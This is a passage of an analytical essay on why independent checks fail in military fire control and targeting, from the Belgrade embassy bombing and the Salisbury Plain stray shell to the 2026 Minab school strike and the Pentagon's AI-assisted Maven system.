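We can conclude little about independent checks from these results, because 36 checks are too few. But the results show what can happen to a double check when an organisation measures only whether people perform it. There was a similar risk in an American fire direction centre of the 1990s, because the second chart operator heard the first operator's figure before he answered. If he was late or unsure, he could call "check" without finishing his own measurement.

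The evidence does not justify abolishing double checks. The confidence interval in Westbrook's study includes both a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error and an increase of about a fifth. Errors were less likely with the 416 doses that nurses chose to double-check when the rules did not require it (odds ratio 0.71, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). Perhaps people check more attentively when they decide for themselves that something needs checking. The nurses who volunteered may also have been more careful to begin with, or had more time.

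Swain and Guttmann considered the objection that having a checker makes the first person careless. The check would do more harm than good only if the first person's extra errors outnumbered the errors the checker caught. If the checker catches nine errors in ten, the first person would have to make more than ten times as many errors as before, and they knew of no such case. But if the checker's judgment depends heavily on the first person's and the checker catches only half the errors, the first person's errors would only have to more than double. The experiments on shared monitoring make that easier to imagine.

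A hospital or an army therefore has good reason to keep a quick check even if it catches only a few errors, as long as nobody relies on it to catch the rest. A check that takes six minutes is harder to defend, because an army could use the same time to make fewer checks and ensure that each one is independent.

### Belgrade, 1999

An organisation can also repeat an error by consulting several records that share the same outdated fact. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber struck China's embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided bombs and killed three Chinese journalists. The bomber was meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency a few hundred metres away. CIA director George Tenet explained the mistake to a congressional committee that July.

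The CIA, which had proposed the target, knew its street address but not its exact position. An officer estimated the position by comparing the address with building numbers on a parallel street, and mistakenly arrived at the embassy's location. This technique can help someone navigate on the ground, but it was far too imprecise for aiming a bomb.

The officer's maps did not reveal the mistake. The Chinese embassy had moved across the city in 1996, and neither the two commercial maps nor the 1997 American government map showed its new location. The military then compared the target with databases of sites it was not supposed to hit. Several included the embassy, but all listed its old address. Later reviewers confirmed that the coordinates matched the target file. Because the file contained the same mistake, this check could not reveal it.

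Suppose that each of five databases had an outdated address for one embassy in 20. If the errors were independent, all five would be wrong about a given embassy about once in three million cases. If four of the databases had copied their addresses from the fifth, all five would be wrong about one embassy in 20. Anyone who counts matching databases as separate confirmations is assuming that their errors are independent, when the databases may have copied the same error.

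This account comes from the agency that chose the target, and China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident. If the account is correct, the check against protected sites was well designed, because it tested something different from what the officer had worked out. It failed because the information in the databases was three years out of date, so the people who consulted them found nothing wrong. At Kunduz, the list was correct but nobody consulted it.

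Better information was available. One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the procurement headquarters and telephoned colleagues about it, but failed to stop the strike. American diplomats had visited the embassy at its new address, and any of them could have recognised the building on a target map, but the people checking the target did not ask them.

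## The Salisbury Plain artillery accident of 2014 and its missed checks

In 2014, British gunners on Salisbury Plain missed an error that anyone could have seen by looking inside a cartridge. On the morning of 5 March, they fired a 105 mm high-explosive shell that should have travelled about 6 km. It flew almost 12 km, left the training area and exploded in a field near the village of Patney, about 300 metres from a railway line, according to BBC News' *Wiltshire stray shell*.

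A farmer heard a loud whistle and an explosion, searched the nearby fields and found nothing. The gunners continued their exercise. Two days later the farmer found the crater while working, and the range's controllers stopped the firing. The fullest account of the accident is the report of the Army's Service Inquiry, a panel of officers who heard witnesses in early 2017. The Ministry of Defence published the report with Donnelly's *Direction to Convene a Service Inquiry (SI) into 105mm HE Artillery Round* (2016), the letter that started the inquiry. The panel's orders were to establish the facts without attributing blame.

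### A sound solution and a wrong cartridge

The cartridge for the L118 Light Gun comes with five bags of propellant, coloured red, white, blue, orange and green. Soldiers set the charge by taking bags out. Charge 1 is the red bag alone, and charge 4 is all but the green bag. The guns were to fire only charge 1 that day, so the crews had to remove four bags from every cartridge. The ammunition specialist who examined the crater concluded that someone had removed only the green bag from one cartridge. The panel agreed that a gun had fired charge 4.

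The battery's firing records are lost, so nobody can recheck the firing solution. But no other shell left the range, and the three extra bags are enough to explain how far this one travelled. Recalculating the solution at the command post, the British name for a battery's fire direction centre, would not have prevented the accident.

The crew failed to carry out a correct order, so the accident was not an example of automation bias. The only way to catch the mistake before firing was to look at the propellant.

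### The checks before firing

F Battery of the 7th Parachute Regiment Royal Horse Artillery had moved into position shortly before midnight. From about 6:45 the next morning, each gun detachment received about 50 rounds and prepared the charges on the ground behind the guns. One member of each detachment, the "coverer", was responsible for taking out the surplus bags and checking the bags that remained. Investigators traced the shell to gun 5 or gun 6. The panel thought gun 5 more likely but could not prove it, so it could not establish who had prepared the cartridge.

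A safety officer then had to check the charges before the crew stored them under a tarpaulin at the gun. The panel concluded that he must have missed one cartridge, because the surplus bags were gone by then and nobody could have put any back. A senior non-commissioned officer on the gun line might also have checked them, but the rules did not require it.

The last check came at loading. A threaded polystyrene bung, called a becket, holds the bags inside the cartridge. The loader was supposed to unscrew it and show the contents to the detachment commander, who would answer "correct" or "wrong". Witnesses from the battery testified that crews did this every time. The panel did not believe them, because a commander who looked into an open cartridge would have seen four bags instead of one.

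The surplus bags offered another way to find the error. Fifty cartridges prepared at charge 1 leave 200 surplus bags, 50 of each colour. If one cartridge kept three bags too many, the pile would have contained 50 green bags but only 49 each of white, blue and orange. A soldier who sorted the bags by colour would have seen the mismatch even if he did not know how many rounds the gun had received. This check would have been independent of anyone's view of what was left inside the cartridges, because it relied on the bags that had been taken out.

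The panel found no evidence that anyone counted the bags before the battery burned them. The rules then required a count before burning but not before firing, so even a crew that followed them might have discovered the mistake only after the shell had landed. The inquiry's report is inconsistent about who was responsible for the count. One section names the senior NCO on the gun line, and another names the battery captain, the gun position officer or a third person. The battery captain's post was vacant during the exercise, and the sergeant major was covering it alongside his own job.

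### What the crew must have heard

A gun fires more loudly and recoils harder with charge 4 than with charge 1. The panel interviewed 14 people who had been on the gun position that morning, and none remembered anything unusual.

It is believable that some of the soldiers noticed nothing. Five guns were firing from two groups about 200 metres apart, and the slope hid one group from the other. If several guns fired together, most soldiers might not have picked out one loud shot. But the panel thought the detachment firing the gun must have noticed something. It concluded that some members of the battery must have known about the shell and made "a conscious decision" not to report it.

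That is a serious finding to rest on experienced gunners' opinions of what a crew would notice. The two panel members who were not Light Gun specialists went to see the difference between charges for themselves, but they watched charge 1 and charge 3 on different days and were paying attention to nothing else. Elsewhere in the report, the panel accepted that nobody could have reported the shot if nobody noticed it. The inference is strong for the few men around the gun but weak for everyone else. The Army could test it on a range with room for the longer shots by having crews fire an unannounced mixture of charges and asking them afterwards what they had noticed.

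A small radar on each gun measures how fast shells leave the barrel. Gun 5's display showed a reading of zero followed by two unusually slow rounds, and investigators took the zero as a sign of the excessive charge. But the panel heard that a zero could have other causes, and an instructor who examined the display had found earlier zeros in its history. A crew used to meaningless zeros had little reason to stop firing when another appeared. Gun 6's radar was faulty and gave no readings, so the two guns could not be compared.

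The observers watching the target area did not report a missing shell. The ammunition specialist thought they should have noticed it, but the panel thought this was unrealistic, because folds in the ground hide some impacts and shells that land together are hard to count. If observers stopped the guns whenever they failed to see a shell land, they would rarely finish a mission. The surviving logs were too poor to show how widely the shells were meant to spread, or whether several guns were firing at once.

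### Three years of lost evidence

The Army required batteries to keep their firing records for only 48 hours, and the crater was discovered about 52 hours after the shot. By then the guns had moved and fired other missions, so investigators could not examine the recoil marks either. But witnesses said that crews usually put the papers in a box and threw them away at the end of the exercise, so some of the missing records may still have existed when the firing stopped. The panel found it "extraordinary" that none of the early investigations had secured the signature of the safety officer on duty.

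The regiment's commanding officer delayed his own inquiry because he feared interfering with the military police investigation. He completed it seven months after the accident, relying mostly on other investigators' reports. Soldiers from the gun position remembered their superiors asking them only whether they had fired the shell. The police referred two members of the battery to the military prosecutors, who decided in May 2016 not to charge them. The Service Inquiry could not begin until that decision, and many witnesses answered its questions with "I can't remember".

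The panel thought the Royal Air Force handled this better, because it believed pilots there could admit mistakes openly so that others could learn from them. It recommended that units investigate within five to ten days, alongside any police inquiry. A faster inquiry would preserve more evidence, but soldiers who might still face prosecution would still have a reason to keep quiet.

### Three rounds on film

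In December 2016, while preparing for the hearings, panel members visited another regiment to watch a Light Gun detachment. The soldiers knew why the visitors had come and that they were filming. During a hurried mission of three rounds, the loader presented each cartridge and the crew spoke the words of the check, but nobody unscrewed the becket, so the commander could not have seen the bags. Neither of the two gunnery instructors on the position noticed, although one was there mainly to look after the visitors. Only the panel's president spotted the omission, and the video confirmed it.

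The commander told the inquiry that he had already seen inside the cartridge a metre away, and "there is no way it could change". The loader made the same point about repeating a check within five seconds. Both were right that bags do not appear in a closed cartridge, but the final check is also there to catch a mistake that everyone missed earlier, which would still be present five seconds later.

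The panel concluded that crews routinely skipped the check, because it was unlikely to have filmed the only other case since 2014. This argument is reasonable. If crews skipped the check in one mission out of 100, a visitor who watched ten missions would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing an omission. Omissions are therefore probably not very rare, but one detachment is too small a sample to show how common they are. The three rounds hardly count as three observations, since a crew that skips the check once in a hurried mission will probably skip it again. The Army had also added several checks since 2014, so the crew in the film had more reason to trust the earlier checks than F Battery did.

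The commander reasoned much like an officer who stops comparing a computer's solutions with the map, except that he relied on his own earlier look and on his colleagues instead of a machine. This kind of complacency evidently does not require a computer, so an army that went back to manual methods would not be rid of it. The accident does not show how much a computer adds to the complacency, because the inquiry had no comparable crew that relied on one.

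### Speed, and a safety officer nobody could name

The panel blamed the skipped checks mainly on a culture it called "first is best". Detachments compete to be ready first and to finish firing first, and almost every gunner the panel interviewed talked about the need for speed. One said that cartridges sometimes went unchecked "just to aid speed". Another described the final check as a delay in getting shells onto the target.

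Everyone on the position can see when a crew is fast, and the crew gets credit at once, but proper checking earns credit only when there is an error to find. The panel recommended that the Royal Artillery change this culture to put safe practice before speed, but it did not propose a way to measure or reward careful checking. For example, an instructor could make the check part of the timed drill by timing a detachment only if its commander had named the colours in the open cartridge.

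The rules required one gun position safety officer with no other duties. When guns were dispersed, a second officer, the gun line safety officer, could help him. In F Battery, junior officers took turns in these and other jobs to gain experience. One captain recalled telling a colleague that he would check some guns and the colleague would check the rest. The captain thought he had probably signed the paperwork, but the panel could not confirm who had been in charge of safety when the gun fired.

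The written rules made this worse. The helper was supposed to supervise no more than two guns in a dispersed position, but he apparently had three, including both suspect guns. According to the Army's safety pamphlet, he was not responsible for checking that the crew loaded the correct charge, but the orders for Salisbury Plain required him to check the charges independently. An officer could obey both by checking the prepared cartridges and leaving the loading to the gun commander, but he could also read the pamphlet and conclude that he did not have to check charges at all.

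The panel also considered the battery's staffing. The regiment had shrunk from 442 people to 357 but still had to provide two six-gun batteries. The gun position officer had not taken the course for his job because the artillery school had stopped running it in 2012. The panel twice concluded that his missing qualification had not contributed to the accident, but elsewhere it said that the combination of an unqualified officer and a sergeant major doing two jobs might have contributed by weakening supervision. The evidence does not show which view is correct.

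### The double sign-off

The authorities changed the rules before the inquiry was complete. Firing resumed on 14 March 2014 with additional checks. A week later, *Range Advice Note 1/14* (Inglis, 2014) ordered artillery units on the Army's ranges to account formally for surplus bags, with two signatures before firing. Soldiers had to prepare charges in a central area instead of at the gun, and ranges had to keep the signed forms for at least 30 days. A senior gunnery instructor also had to be present in every gun area during live firing. Inglis said these measures would last until the investigation ended, but the Army wrote similar rules into its permanent safety pamphlet that year.

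By 2017, the sergeant major might supervise the preparation, two officers might sign for it and others might look before the cartridges reached the detachment. The coverer and the detachment commander then checked again. Witnesses called this build-up of precautions "safety silting". The panel thought it had made crews complacent, and wrote that adding another responsible person "directs responsibility away from the actual gun commander". The commander the panel had filmed agreed, saying that more people were checking than needed to.

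The argument has some support from the experiments in which people checked less when they believed a partner was checking too, but this does not mean that the extra checks made firing more dangerous. Suppose that a detachment commander working alone would catch 95 of every 100 wrongly prepared cartridges, and five would reach the gun. If an officer checks first and catches 90, the commander has only ten left to find. Two checks are worse than one only if trust in the officer makes the commander miss more than half of those ten. These rates are invented. The panel had no real ones and did not compare how often crews made or missed mistakes before and after 2014.

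The timing also weakens the argument, because the Army introduced the added layers after the accident. F Battery failed to notice the wrong cartridge under the simpler system, although that system already had several checks. The panel thought the new rules would have prevented the accident if the battery had followed them.

The evidence suggests that some of the added checks are worth more than others. The bag count can expose an error that everyone who looked into the cartridge has missed. Another officer looking into the same cartridge adds less, particularly if he knows that a colleague has already signed for it. But the count can also fail. The panel estimated that 300 rounds at charge 1 leave about 1,200 bags to count before anyone can fire, and a tired soldier could easily sign for the number he expected.

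The inquiry made 27 recommendations, which included both strengthening and reducing checks. The panel wanted the Army to keep the new form for recording surplus bags but remove a layer of checking, perhaps by no longer requiring an instructor at the start of every practice. It also wanted a signed record whenever one safety officer took over from another, and clearer rules about who checked charges when the guns were dispersed. Where possible, safety officers were to come from outside the unit, since they would not share its pride in being fast.

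The panel also encouraged ranges to set a maximum charge and let crews change charges below it, as they would in war. When every gun may fire only one charge and the surplus bags are elsewhere, the crew sees the same single red bag hundreds of times. Varying the charge would give the final check more purpose, because the detachment commander would need to look into each cartridge to see whether it held the charge ordered. But crews would also handle more bags at the gun and have more chances to get one wrong, and the panel did not estimate whether better checking would make up for this.

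The Army had responded to stray shells with new rules before. In Hansard's *Larkhill Range* (1963), the war minister told Parliament that the orders for that range had recently been revised twice, which he hoped would prevent further accidents. In April 1988, a 105 mm shell from a Light Gun on Salisbury Plain landed in a back garden in the village of Enford. A piece of metal hit a boy at school but did not injure him. A defence minister said the gun crew had probably made a drill mistake and that more safeguards might follow, according to Hansard (1988). Neither statement describes the error in detail, so these cases only give reason to doubt that another rule will be enough by itself.

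### Fort Sill, 1989

Too much propellant had far worse results at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, on 27 September 1989, when a howitzer shell flew half a mile too far and landed beside trainees lining up to leave a rifle range. *Reunion gives some Soldiers closure* (Crawley, 2009) reports that three trainees died, a drill sergeant died later from his injuries, and about two dozen other soldiers were hurt. An officer quoted in Deseret News' *Errant shell kills 3 soldiers, hurts 23 in Oklahoma* said the range would have been empty 10 to 15 minutes later.

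The shell at Patney missed by several times that distance and landed in a field. The harm from a wrong charge depends heavily on who is where the shell lands, so an army that investigates thoroughly only after a death will miss many chances to learn from the same mistake.

*Soldiers Charged in Artillery Lapse That Killed Three*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the U.S. Army charged a sergeant and a specialist from the firing battery with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty for using too much powder. None of these accounts explains who was supposed to check the charge or how the error got past that person. The Fort Sill accident is therefore good evidence of what a wrong charge can do, but the accounts do not establish whether the crew skipped a check, as the British panel believed F Battery had.

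### A wrong charge in Vietnam

The US Army's *Special Operational Report* (1968) describes a Vietnam War accident in which an American battery fired charge 7 after its fire direction centre had correctly computed charge 4. The shells landed in an American base camp, killing one soldier and wounding 37. The Army traced the error to a breakdown in the double check and read-back of commands between the fire direction centre and the officer in charge of the guns. The gun crews may have loaded what they were told to, in which case opening the cartridges would have confirmed the wrong charge. Only someone who compared the order at the guns with the original solution could have found the error.

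Nobody realised at first that the shells were American. The camp's commander assumed the enemy was attacking, and American units began firing at suspected mortar positions. A radar operator then reported mortar shells coming towards the camp, and a lookout in a tower saw flashes in the same direction. Both had detected a friendly mortar unit firing away from the camp. The neighbouring division had not reported that unit's position to the people directing the camp's fire.

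The radar and the lookout separately gave the correct location of the mortars, but neither showed whose mortars they were. The first error made the wrong answer to that question more believable, because shells had landed in the camp a few minutes earlier.

This second mistake comes closer to automation bias than the wrong charge does, since repeated radar reports helped persuade a commander to fire despite contrary evidence. The neighbouring division had refused permission to fire, and his own batteries objected that the target was in a no-fire zone, but he ordered the mission anyway. The radar was only part of what misled him, because he also had the lookout's report and a camp full of casualties. The batteries fired 34 rounds, which killed 12 people at a friendly installation and wounded 40. By then, only 23 minutes had passed since the incident began.

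## When software also proposes the target

The commander in Vietnam had the mortars' position right but was wrong about whose they were. This kind of error matters more when software both proposes the target and computes how to hit it. AFATDS also recommends attacks, but usually on targets an observer has reported. If a program finds a target in satellite images and intelligence files, the officer who approves it may be the first person to look at it closely in years.

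When software also proposes the target, the operator has to check the numbers, whether the software has identified the object correctly, and whether the object is still used the same way. The usual checks on coordinates don't help with the last two. A building's coordinates stay the same when soldiers move out and a school moves in, so a read-back, a second entry and a second computer will all confirm the position.

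A precise coordinate can make an old label more convincing. If a screen shows "naval base" beside a position accurate to a metre or two, a busy officer can easily assume that both are equally reliable, even though someone may have measured the position last month and typed the label 15 years ago. The officer also starts from the computer's answer, whereas the West Point cadets had to identify each aircraft themselves before they saw any advice.

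### The Maven Smart System

The U.S. military's main tool of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. At the time, analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching video, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told Congress in written testimony (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

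Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports, and uses AI to pick out possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stores (The Business Standard, *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*). Staff can then move a possible target into a queue for commanders to consider. They used to do this by hand across eight or nine systems, Stanley said in a demonstration reported by KTVZ. Maven can also suggest which targets to attack first and with what munitions, according to Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude search and summarise documents for it. If Maven takes a wrong label from a database, the error can carry through to its ranking of targets and the munitions it suggests.

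On 9 March 2026, nine days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) quotes a former senior defence official who thought the new status could lead commanders to direct strikes from Maven, instead of using it to find targets that people then review elsewhere.

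Emelia Probasco, one of the researchers who compared Patriot with Aegis, told DefenseScoop that the armed services had no formal training for Maven because it had not been a program of record. By May, Maven had more than 50,000 users. Patriot crews did receive formal training, but Hawley thought it had left them unable to question the system.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

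Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that the school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards navy base. Its building had once been part of that base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building were gone, and the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

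The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps to develop targets, still listed the building as military. Officers at U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, used the agency's data to create the strike coordinates. These details come from people briefed on the Pentagon investigation's preliminary findings. If the details are right, the coordinates were correct for the building the officers had chosen, and the missiles hit it. The mistake was a shared error, like the outdated embassy address in Belgrade in 1999, because everyone who relied on the agency's record would have agreed that the building was military.

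In 2019 an intelligence analyst recorded that the site now contained a school, according to a Bloomberg report published in Russian by InoSMI as *Обо всем знали* (2026). But the analyst entered the note in a system that was not connected to the official target database. Analysts reviewed the site several times afterward without correcting the database, which dates from the 1980s and depends on manual entry.

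InoSMI also repeats an earlier New York Times report that the people selecting targets had used images not updated for seven years. The age of the images may not fully explain the mistake. A commercial satellite image from 2018 already showed the playground's markings, so the targeting images, from about 2019, should have included the playground too. Someone who examined them closely might have recognised a school, unless the targeting images were much less sharp than the commercial one.

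### The three causes in Bloomberg's investigation

In September 2026, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises the three causes it gives for the strike as outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and over-reliance on AI under time pressure.

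The evidence for outdated intelligence is the strongest. Several news organisations reported it from their own sources, and anyone can compare the satellite images. Outdated intelligence explains why the school was on a target list, but not why nobody removed it.

The second cause was the loss of staff who might have removed the target. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team had fallen from ten people to one (Zhang, 2026, *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*). No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Their programme, which ran from 2022 to 2025, called for staff to map where civilians were before an attack (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*).

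Such a map could have provided an independent check, because its makers would not have had to rely on the target database. The school also had its own website, according to *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters report in The Business Standard. But the full team might still have missed the school. None of these accounts reports how many proposed targets the team used to examine or how often it found a mistake.

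The evidence for over-reliance on AI is weaker. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With Maven's help, staff built and vetted target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. If they did not check the intelligence themselves because they had received no warning, they made an omission error. But they may have checked it anyway, and Erfan's summary does not establish what they looked at.

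Palantir told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault. This is consistent with the investigators' finding. Users can believe a program does more than it does even when it works as designed, so the screen should show what the software has not checked.

Time pressure in the first days of the war can't explain why the record stayed wrong from 2019 until 2026, because the analysts who reviewed the site in those years were not choosing 1,000 targets a day. At most, time pressure explains why nobody corrected their mistake once the war began.

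### What is official and what is disputed

The Pentagon has officially said little more than that it is investigating. It had released no findings by late November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that in September the military had not yet formally acknowledged responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran. By July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible", but doubted that anyone could reach a conclusive answer.

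Almost everything else about how the school became a target comes from unnamed officials, who broadly agree about the outdated record but disagree about the part AI played. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they thought was an ordinary human one. Albergotti's sources agreed, saying that the compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades and that reviewers would have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike. A computer could then have compared old and new images, but only if a reviewer had noticed something odd and asked for the comparison.

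EconoTimes, however, relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Both accounts could be true. If people had put the wrong label in the database, Maven could have recommended the building without malfunctioning, much as FADAC could compute a correct solution for the wrong place. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, but automation bias could still have influenced that person.

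Cohen's report for CNN is harder to reconcile with over-reliance on AI. Cohen's sources said that senior commanders, for "expediency", had bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. A commander who knowingly overrides a warning to save time is taking a risk with other people's lives, which is different from automation bias. The commanders' staff may still have trusted Maven too much, and only a record of who opened which files could show how much each failure contributed.

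### The case for the software

The military's main argument for Maven is that people working alone also miss things. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* that his staff left much of their information unexamined because they had too few analysts. Stanley argues that advanced AI can sort through large amounts of data faster than any analyst alone, and often more accurately. He reports that American forces struck about 13,000 targets within weeks, which is good evidence of speed. But he gives no rate of mistaken targets for Maven or for the methods it replaced, so his figures are not evidence of accuracy.

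Albergotti goes further and suggests that AI probably would not have made the mistake at Minab, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. This is plausible for a system connected to the internet and told to search for schools. It is less persuasive as a defence of the system the military was using, which some users wrongly believed was already looking for such problems.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that humans make the final decisions to strike, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*. Palantir likewise says that people select and approve the targets. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the important difference was between AI that supports these decisions and AI that controls them. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply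 when an officer approves nearly everything the software proposes, because his approvals would look the same whether he was agreeing with good proposals or failing to examine them.

After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Palantir added a function to Maven that rereads the intelligence behind a target and flags inaccuracies that people have missed. This could prevent a similar strike if Maven can read the analyst's note as well as the official record. If the note remains in a separate system, the new function will find no inconsistency, and staff may take the lack of a flag as confirmation.

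### Somalia, Syria and Gaza

Maven's earlier use in Somalia is a possible test of the claim that it makes strikes more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published with The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, analyzes American strikes there. The military introduced Maven at an air base in Somalia in December 2017, after its developers had trained it on thousands of hours of local drone footage. Shabibi reports that civilian harm then rose, and finds no evidence that AI reduced it.

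But the rules for strikes had also changed. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump approved treating parts of Somalia as an area of active hostilities, which relaxed the limits meant to protect civilians. The military announced 35 airstrikes in the country in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. If the average strike had harmed as many civilians in 2019 as in 2017, total harm would have risen by 80 per cent without any change in accuracy.

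Dividing the harm by the number of strikes would not fully solve this problem. Maven may have helped the military find more targets and so carry out more strikes. If so, the software would have caused some of the extra harm even if each strike was no less accurate. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with others from the same months under the same rules. Shabibi notes that the number of Maven-assisted strikes is still classified. Even the Pentagon may not always know which strikes used Maven. Asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether they had involved AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*.

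The Somalia analysis therefore gives good reason to doubt that anyone has demonstrated better accuracy, but it does not show that Maven caused the additional harm.

Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which Maven's role is clearer. In 2019, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that the American troops had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat. He said that they were farm labourers on their way home, but the military rejected his claim. Nobody disputes that Maven found a real vehicle, but detecting it could not establish who was inside.

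The best-known earlier controversy concerned Israel's Lavender system. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Twenty seconds would not be enough for such an examination, so the accounts conflict about what officers did as well as what the software was.

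### How long verification takes

The time available for such checks was one subject of a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, but nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

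One of the witnesses, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, later told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" amount of time to confirm that targets were legitimate. He also warned that when a machine does most of the work of combining intelligence, a design flaw can have outsized effects. Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decisions does not resolve these concerns, because an officer can make one in a few seconds without opening a recent picture of the building.

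People may still be able to verify targets when software proposes them quickly. Suppose it takes ten minutes to open a recent image of a site, compare it with the label and search for a school or hospital nearby. Checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours of work, which ten people working eight hours a day could finish in just over two days. Under this assumption, the military could have checked the first day's targets with a fairly small team, since people had identified many of them long before the war.

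Ten minutes may be far too optimistic. InoSMI reports that American intelligence agencies needed more than a year to collect new images and update several thousand old targets in North Korea. If they updated 3,000 targets in a year, 1,000 would take about four months at that pace, and 300 about five weeks. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that the United States added hundreds of locations to its lists for Iran in the weeks before the war, so checking only the new ones could have taken most of that time. To check everything at that pace, commanders would have to begin much earlier or strike fewer places at first. They could also check the date and source of every record quickly, and save the slower work for buildings near civilians or with old labels.

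Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could repeat this mistake faster if it only copied what the military already did. He thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, and he puts less weight on who makes the decision.

The military's handling of Minab gives some support to his concern. After a notable strike, analysts normally do a full review of the images and other intelligence about it. According to Cohen, nobody had ordered this review by early July, and Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews. An American official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the usual review. But people were still choosing targets in Iran while that investigation remained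 unpublished, and Cohen's sources thought its interviews could have helped them avoid another mistake.

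## Checks that can catch a shared error

A recent picture of the school in Minab could have exposed the wrong label because the picture did not come from the target database. A fire direction centre needs a similar independent reference and usually has several at hand, such as a compass, a map, a GPS receiver and the observer's own words. The difficulty is getting people to use them at the right moment without delaying urgent fire.

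### What the screen shows

Changes to the display are the easiest remedies, because programmers make them once and they add little or no time to each mission. One such change would stop software from silently filling in missing values, which would expose a charge left over from the last mission or a target height that nobody entered.

The best evidence that this kind of measure works comes from aviation, but it is limited. All 13 wrong-position cases known to Airbus happened on aircraft without the upgrade that took the starting position from GPS. If airlines installed the upgrade at a steady pace from 2013, upgraded aircraft did only about 12 per cent of the flying between 2010 and 2016. In that case, even if the upgrade did nothing, there was about a one in five chance that none of the 13 cases would involve an upgraded aircraft. The stronger reason to trust the upgrade is that it replaced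 a typed position with one measured by GPS.

A receiver should also label its own position as such. The controller at Kandahar saw valid coordinates with no indication that they were his own. He passed them on by voice, so a label would have helped only if he had noticed it. A digital message could include the label, and the bomber's computer could reject the sender's position as a target. Harel wants an alarm that continues for as long as the receiver's mode conflicts with the task. This is better than a single beep, which someone changing a battery could easily miss.

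The screen should show the hemisphere and datum beside every coordinate, with "south" written out because the letter S has two meanings. These labels matter more as data passes between systems. In February 2026, an American howitzer fired using a target and data supplied by the Marine Corps, according to Breaking Defense's *Army and Marine Corps successfully shared fire mission data at recent exercise* (2026).

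Modern War Institute's *Coalition Fires Quick-Reference (AXS/ASCA/CDS)* (2025) is a checklist for passing targets between Polish, British and American systems. It appears to belong to a fictional scenario, not to official procedure, but much of its advice is sensible. It tells soldiers to say the datum aloud before the coordinates, convert anything on a national grid, and compare two points with a paper map. They also check a coloured banner on which green means "fire", but the banner can show only that the datum is right, so an officer could mistake green for approval of the target. The checklist also misstates the precision of two grid formats, giving 100 m for an eight-digit reference and 10 m for a ten-digit one. The correct figures are 10 m and 1 m.

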